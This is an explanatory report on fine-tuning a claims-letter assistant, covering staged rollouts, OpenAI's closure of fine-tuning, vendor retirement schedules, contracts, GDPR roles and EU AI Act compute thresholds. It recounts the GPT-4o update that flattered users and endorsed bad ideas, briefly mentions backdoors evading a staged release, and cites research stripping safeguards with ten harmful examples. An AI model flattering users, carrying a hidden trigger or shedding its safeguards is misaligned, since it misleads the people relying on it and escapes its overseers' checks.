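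The calculation assumes that the normal rate stays at 1%. After a storm, for example, claimants may send longer and angrier letters, and both versions may fail more often. The company should therefore compare the two versions on the same days before concluding that the new one caused the extra failures.

The insurer has a different problem, because it gets too few letters. Its assistant writes 20,000 replies a year, or about 80 each working day, and 5% of those is four a day, so collecting 2,000 results would take two years. The insurer could instead have the new version write a second draft for every letter. A few handlers would grade these drafts, but nobody would send them. This would produce 2,000 results in five weeks and put no claimant at risk, although the grading would take staff time and the vendor would process every letter twice.

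#### Slow harms, rare harms and flattery

A daily count of failures can't include harms that nobody notices that day. If the assistant misstates an appeal deadline, the claimant may find out only when the appeal arrives too late. By then the new version may have been answering every letter for months. The insurer should keep checking a random sample of old replies after the staged release ends.

A staged release can also miss rare harms. If the new version reveals someone's diagnosis once in 10,000 answers, a company that sends it 2,000 requests a day has an 18% chance of seeing at least one case on a given day. After full release, there would be about four a day. One leaked diagnosis also barely changes a count of 20, so a single severe failure should stop the release, whatever the total. A backdoor might never appear during a staged release because its trigger may not arrive in that time.

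Some harmful changes look like improvements in testing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to the account OpenAI published a week later, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

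OpenAI changed the model's standing instruction late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began restoring the previous model version, which took about 24 hours. An alarm based on complaints or low ratings probably wouldn't have gone off during the trial, because people tend to rate flattery well. The warning came from a few testers whose impressions OpenAI had no way of counting. Similarly, a claims department might not notice that an assistant's drafts are too generous until someone adds up the payments, because the drafts please both handlers and claimants.

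OpenAI could switch back within days because it still had the earlier version and ran the service itself. A customer of a fine-tuning vendor can switch back only while the vendor still serves the older model.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

Vendors regularly retire models, meaning they stop serving them, because newer models are usually better and every old one takes up processors that the vendor could use for something else. OpenAI is going further and closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform.

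| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | No new jobs for organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 close |
| 15 December 2026, originally 6 January 2027 | No new jobs for the remaining customers |
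| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini close |

In November, OpenAI still gave 6 January 2027 as the last date for new jobs. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December, quotes a notice in which OpenAI moved that date up to 15 December. A customer that had planned a final training run for after Christmas can no longer do it.

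Customers can use their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. In August, OpenAI listed the model families due to close on 23 October as upcoming closures. By November it had removed all of them from that list, which suggests that it closed them on schedule and that customers can no longer use models tuned from them.

The remaining customers probably expected more notice. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. In a May 2026 forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user predicted six months' notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave three months' notice when it announced the January closures on 14 October 2026 and, as Digital Matters points out, gave no reason for the shorter period.

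By 14 January, a company with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini at OpenAI will have lost all four kinds of rollback. The base model shuts down that day, so the company can't fall back on it, and the tuned model's older versions and checkpoints will stop working along with the current version because they all need that base model. Retraining will already have been impossible for a month, and Digital Matters notes that OpenAI has no other base model for these customers to retrain on.

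OpenAI has closed tuned models before, on varying terms. In August 2023 it announced that models made with its original fine-tuning service would stop working on 4 January 2024 and customers would have to tune new ones. But when it retired a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, it said the models customers had tuned from it were "not affected by this deprecation", according to an older list from OpenAI. Such a promise applied only to the retirement being announced. OpenAI made the same promise in 2024 about models tuned from babbage-002 and davinci-002, then included them in the closures of October 2026.

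Retirement doesn't necessarily delete anything. OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some paying users wanted more time, according to its announcement of the model's final removal from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). A company whose tuned model contains personal data should therefore delete the model and its training files instead of assuming that the shutdown will do it.

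### How Microsoft, Amazon and Google retire models

Microsoft gives tuned models more time. It describes two phases of retirement. When training retires, customers can no longer tune that base model but can still deploy models they have already tuned. When deployment retires, requests to those models return errors.

According to a June 2026 schedule from Microsoft, the base version of GPT-4.1 was to retire on Foundry on 14 October 2026. Existing customers can keep tuning it until at least 14 April 2027 and can use their tuned models until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI closes its own tuned versions. Microsoft has already postponed the last date for using tuned GPT-4o models to 1 October 2027, from the 31 March 2027 given in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

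Most customers leaving OpenAI can't use this. OpenAI doesn't give them the tuned weights, so they would have to train again on Foundry. The later training dates are only for existing customers, and for everyone else, training ended when the base model retired in October.

Microsoft sets a base model's retirement date at launch, normally for 18 months later, and emails customers at least 60 days before that date. It does not grant extensions on request. Some newer models get less time. In the June schedule, GPT-5 had 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each had about 12.

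When a base model retires, Microsoft automatically moves many ordinary deployments to its replacement. In March 2026, for example, it moved some GPT-4o deployments to GPT-5.1. If the insurer plans to return to the base model in an emergency, it may find that Microsoft has replaced that model with one the insurer has never tested. Customers can turn automatic upgrades off, but the deployment then stops working on the retirement date. Turning them off is probably the better choice for a fallback, because an error is easier to notice than a change in behaviour.

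Google also redirects some requests to newer models. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirements, Gemini API calls to the base Gemini 2.5 Flash model were due to go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026, at the newer model's price. An adapter made for Gemini 2.5 Flash wouldn't fit the newer model, so Google couldn't redirect a tuned model's requests in the same way without losing the customer's tuning.

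On Amazon Bedrock, a base model becomes "legacy" for a period before Amazon withdraws it. AWS generally promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, but that promise may not cover a base model, since AWS could argue that one model among dozens isn't a function. With open-weight models, customers can avoid the problem by importing their own weights for Bedrock to run, because the imported model doesn't depend on a Bedrock base model that Amazon could retire.

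In the table below, a dash marks a point that the insurer would have to settle with the vendor before it signs.

| Vendor | Warning before a base model retires | What happens to models tuned from it | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months by policy; three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | They stop on the same day | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch; email at least 60 days before | For the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, existing customers can train for about six more months and use the models for a year | June 2026; policy undated |
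| AWS (Bedrock) | A "legacy" period before withdrawal | – | – |
| Google | – | – | – |

Vendors can retire open-weight models too. Microsoft's June schedule also gave a retirement date for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can still download. Unlike with a closed model, a customer who has exported the adapter can run it somewhere else.

### A migration plan

Microsoft recommends that every AI application in live use have a named owner, a record of retirement dates, a tested fallback deployment, and a plan for rolling changes out and back. A short script can check the retirement dates every day, because OpenAI's list of models includes a shutdown date where one exists and Microsoft's gives separate dates for training and use. In Microsoft's documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers, but in the data that the script reads, "Deprecated" means that the model is no longer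 available.

If the insurer needs two weeks to prepare the letters and train the new model, two weeks to test it and five weeks to grade second drafts, the migration takes 63 days. That is three days longer than Microsoft's minimum email notice, so the insurer should work backwards from the published retirement date instead of waiting for the email, and allow time for a failed first attempt.

A company that still depends on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini at OpenAI has no such margin. On 5 December 2026 it had ten days left for new jobs and 40 until the shutdown, with Christmas in between. It could proceed as follows:

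1. Find every place where its software uses the model, including old pilots and add-ons from other companies. Download the training files, settings, instructions and test results.
2. Run the tuned model on the full set of test questions and save the answers. After 14 January this comparison will be impossible. The answers are for grading the replacement, since OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing ones.
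3. Test OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, with a detailed instruction and a few example replies. Digital Matters reports that it costs less per token but reasons before it answers by default, which can slow it down, raise the total cost and break older code that calls tools.
4. At the same time, tune an open-weight model with a vendor that lets customers export the weights, and put it through the same tests.
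5. Release the better candidate in stages while the old model still works, and practise switching back at least once.
6. After the shutdown, delete the tuned model, its checkpoints and the uploaded files at OpenAI, and ask for confirmation.

An untuned model may be good enough. These customers tuned models from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-6 Luna is considerably newer. If the tuning mostly taught the old model a format or a tone, a good instruction may now get the same result without storing any letters in a vendor's model weights. But an instruction may perform much worse than a classifier tuned on thousands of the company's own decisions.

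Even a better model can break the software around it. Microsoft warns that changing only the model's name when moving between model generations can silently alter the format of answers and the use of tools, according to a September summary of its guidance by news.baeke.info (2026). It recommends releasing the new model in stages because tests before release can miss such faults. In its worked example, a company ends up keeping two models for different tasks, which may suit the insurer too. A new model could draft the routine letters while handlers write the difficult ones until the model has passed those tests.

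The fallback for the new service should not fail for the same reason the service does. Two versions tuned on the same base model will both stop working when the vendor retires that model, and two models at the same vendor will both become unavailable if the vendor suspends the account. A sensible arrangement for the insurer would be to use the previous tuned version after a bad release, an untuned model from a second vendor during longer failures, and approved letter templates when neither works. If the claims department keeps enough trained handlers and practises once a year, it can answer letters without the assistant, as it once did, while the engineers build a replacement.

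## Who is legally responsible for a tuned model

Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts a letter that wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, or that reveals another policyholder's diagnosis. One company made the base model, another may have tuned and served it, and the insurer supplied the examples and sent the letter. Their contracts determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but data protection law and the EU's AI Act give each of them duties that a contract can't remove.

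### How contracts divide the risk

Under its terms of 10 January 2026, Thinking Machines Lab accepts no responsibility or liability to customers for the creation of tuned models. The customer is responsible for its datasets, which must suit the purpose, comply with the law and respect other people's rights. The company provides models and their outputs "as is". If another company made the base model, the customer must also accept that company's terms.

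The customer must also indemnify the vendor, which means paying the vendor's losses from claims that arise from the customer's fine-tuning, its data, its use of the outputs or its breaches of the terms. The vendor doesn't indemnify the customer. Each side's total liability is normally limited to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, but this limit doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity.

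If the insurer had paid $2,000 in fees and a leaked diagnosis cost each company $150,000, the vendor could ask the insurer for its full $150,000 loss, while the insurer could normally recover no more than $2,000 from the vendor. That limit does not apply if the vendor was grossly negligent or broke the law. But the insurer would be in a weak position, because uploading medical letters breaks the vendor's acceptable use policy.

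Large cloud companies may offer more protection. In its 2024 service terms, AWS promised to defend customers against claims that the output of certain Amazon models infringed intellectual property rights, and to pay any settlement or judgment. The indemnity still applied after tuning, but it excluded claims that would not have arisen without the customer's fine-tuning and claims caused by the customer's own data. If a handler had pasted paragraphs from a medical textbook into old replies and the assistant repeated them, the insurer would have had to pay. If the base model would have written the same paragraphs anyway, AWS would still have been responsible, but the insurer might have had to prove this after the base model was no longer available.

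This kind of indemnity also doesn't cover a leaked diagnosis or a wrong appeal deadline, which are more likely problems for a claims department. The insurer should check the current wording, since AWS updated its terms in May 2026. It should also ask any vendor for an indemnity against the vendor's own security failures, and for a limit on what the insurer has to pay in return.

### Controller and processor

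The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In its data processing agreement, Thinking Machines Lab calls the customer the controller and itself the processor. It promises to follow the customer's documented instructions and to tell the customer immediately if it believes an instruction breaks EU or UK privacy law. The customer promises that it collected the data lawfully and has a lawful basis for sharing it.

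The insurer may find that promise difficult to keep. Policyholders wrote their letters to make claims, not to train a model. The insurer has to show that training is compatible with the original purpose or find a separate legal basis for it. It also needs to qualify for one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions for health data. The vendor can't meet these requirements on the insurer's behalf. As controller, the insurer also has to choose a vendor with adequate safeguards and respond to erasure requests.

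A person harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. When both are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from either one, and the company that paid can recover the other's share. The insurer might therefore have to compensate a policyholder in full for a failure that was partly the vendor's. Under Thinking Machines Lab's standard terms, it would then have to seek the vendor's share through confidential arbitration in San Francisco.

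These roles depend on what each company does with the data, whatever the contract calls them. If the vendor decided to train its own products on the insurer's letters, it would become a controller for that use. It would need its own legal basis and its own exception for health data, and would normally have to inform the policyholders. If the insurer had agreed to this by switching on a data-sharing setting, the insurer would also have to justify giving medical letters to another controller. The vendor would also be acting as a controller if it used usage records that identified individual claims handlers to develop new products.

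### When tuning creates a new model under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a working product built around a model, such as the claims assistant with its standing instruction, filters and tools. The Act's main duties fall on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

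The EU AI Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes a customer the provider of a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission therefore proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under this test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

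Customers often don't know that figure. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or a third of 10^25 for a base model with systemic risk.

For many language models, the Commission accepts this estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the insurer tunes a model with 8 billion weights. If its 20,000 examples average about 830 tokens, including the instruction and the letter, three epochs come to 50 million tokens:

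6 × 8 billion × 50 million = 2.4 × 10^18 operations

A third of 10^23 is about 3.3 × 10^22, or roughly 14,000 times as much. The insurer would need about 280 million letters to reach it. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing than the formula gives, because the software doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights.

The insurer can sometimes estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. Meta has said it trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 100,000 times the number of operations in the insurer's job.

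On a managed service, the insurer might not count as the company that modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer tunes through an API. A vendor that never releases the weights therefore has a weaker case that the customer modified the model than a vendor that lets customers download them.

If a customer did cross the threshold, it couldn't avoid these duties just by keeping the model in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service for others, or for processes that affect people's rights. The customer would have to document only its own changes and training data. But if the base model had systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk in the tuned model.

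California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A job the size of the insurer's would add about one 40-millionth of that threshold.

### Small changes that the threshold misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Qi and colleagues removed most of two models' safeguards with ten harmful examples. Even if those examples came to 10,000 tokens over the whole run, tuning a model with 7 billion weights on them would take 4.2 × 10^14 operations, about one 80-millionth of the lower fallback threshold.

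The Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. During its 2025 consultation, the Commission considered a lower threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The insurer's job would also have fallen below that figure by a factor of more than 1,000.

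Lowering the threshold further would not solve the problem. The insurer's job takes about 5,700 times as much computing as the ten-example attack, so any threshold low enough to cover the attack would also cover the insurer and nearly everyone else who tunes a model. Most of them would then have to write documentation and copyright policies, which wouldn't restore any refusals a model lost in tuning.

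The Commission has some room to act against a small but dangerous change. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could argue that a company that stripped the safeguards from a leading model had become its provider, however little computing power it used. But the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition itself. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

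Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 that policymakers focus on overseeing how people use customised models. That seems a better way to deal with harmful fine-tuning than a lower compute threshold, and the AI Act already takes a similar approach to certain uses.

### When the use is high-risk

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their purpose, regardless of how much training they involved. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Even without such a change, the insurer may be the provider of its assistant, since the Commission says a company can become a system's provider by building a model into the system and putting it into service.

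The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) proposed how to apply the list. The table applies the draft to several ways the insurer might use its tuned model.

| Use | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
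| Drafting replies to health insurance claims | No | Claims management |
| Checking a claim or calculating the payout | No | Claims management |
| Recommending a higher premium or an exclusion for a health policyholder | Yes | Risk assessment or pricing |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No | Not life or health insurance |
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare benefits, on behalf of an authority | Yes | Access to public benefits |
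| Rating claims handlers by how many drafts they process | Yes | Evaluation of workers |

The claims assistant as planned therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk category. But suppose that a year later the underwriting department started using it to read medical letters and suggest exclusions at policy renewal. The system would then be high-risk, even though nobody had retrained the model and the additional training compute was zero.

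The insurer can reduce this risk by stating what the assistant is for. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider describes it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. The assistant's instructions should therefore rule out underwriting, pricing and staff appraisal, and the insurer should block access for the departments that do this work to help enforce the rule.

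The Act has an exception for systems that only prepare material for a human decision. A system that finds the relevant letters for an underwriter might qualify, but one that recommends an exclusion would not. The exception also doesn't apply to systems that profile people, for example by predicting their future health.

The boundary of the high-risk category could still change. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises objections from European actuaries, who fear that the draft could bring standard pricing methods such as mortality tables into the category. The final guidelines are expected at the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the company Secure Privacy. The insurer should check whether the Commission has kept the passage on claims management.

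### The postponed dates

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for listed uses such as health insurance pricing. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems need human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements.

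A private company's high-risk system that is already in service before the relevant date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule could be hard to apply to an insurer that uses a tuned model for pricing and retrains it after every few erasure requests. Removing six letters from the training data doesn't seem like a significant change, but moving to a new base model might be. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modifications and on responsibility along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

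A duty to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect may already apply to the ordinary claims assistant. It has applied to providers of new text-generating systems since 2 August 2026 and to providers of certain older ones since 2 December. Mayer Brown describes a possible exemption for strictly technical content that stays inside a company, but the insurer posts its letters to claimants. The insurer should ask its lawyers whether the duty covers drafts that a handler checks and edits, and ask the vendor whether its service adds the marking.
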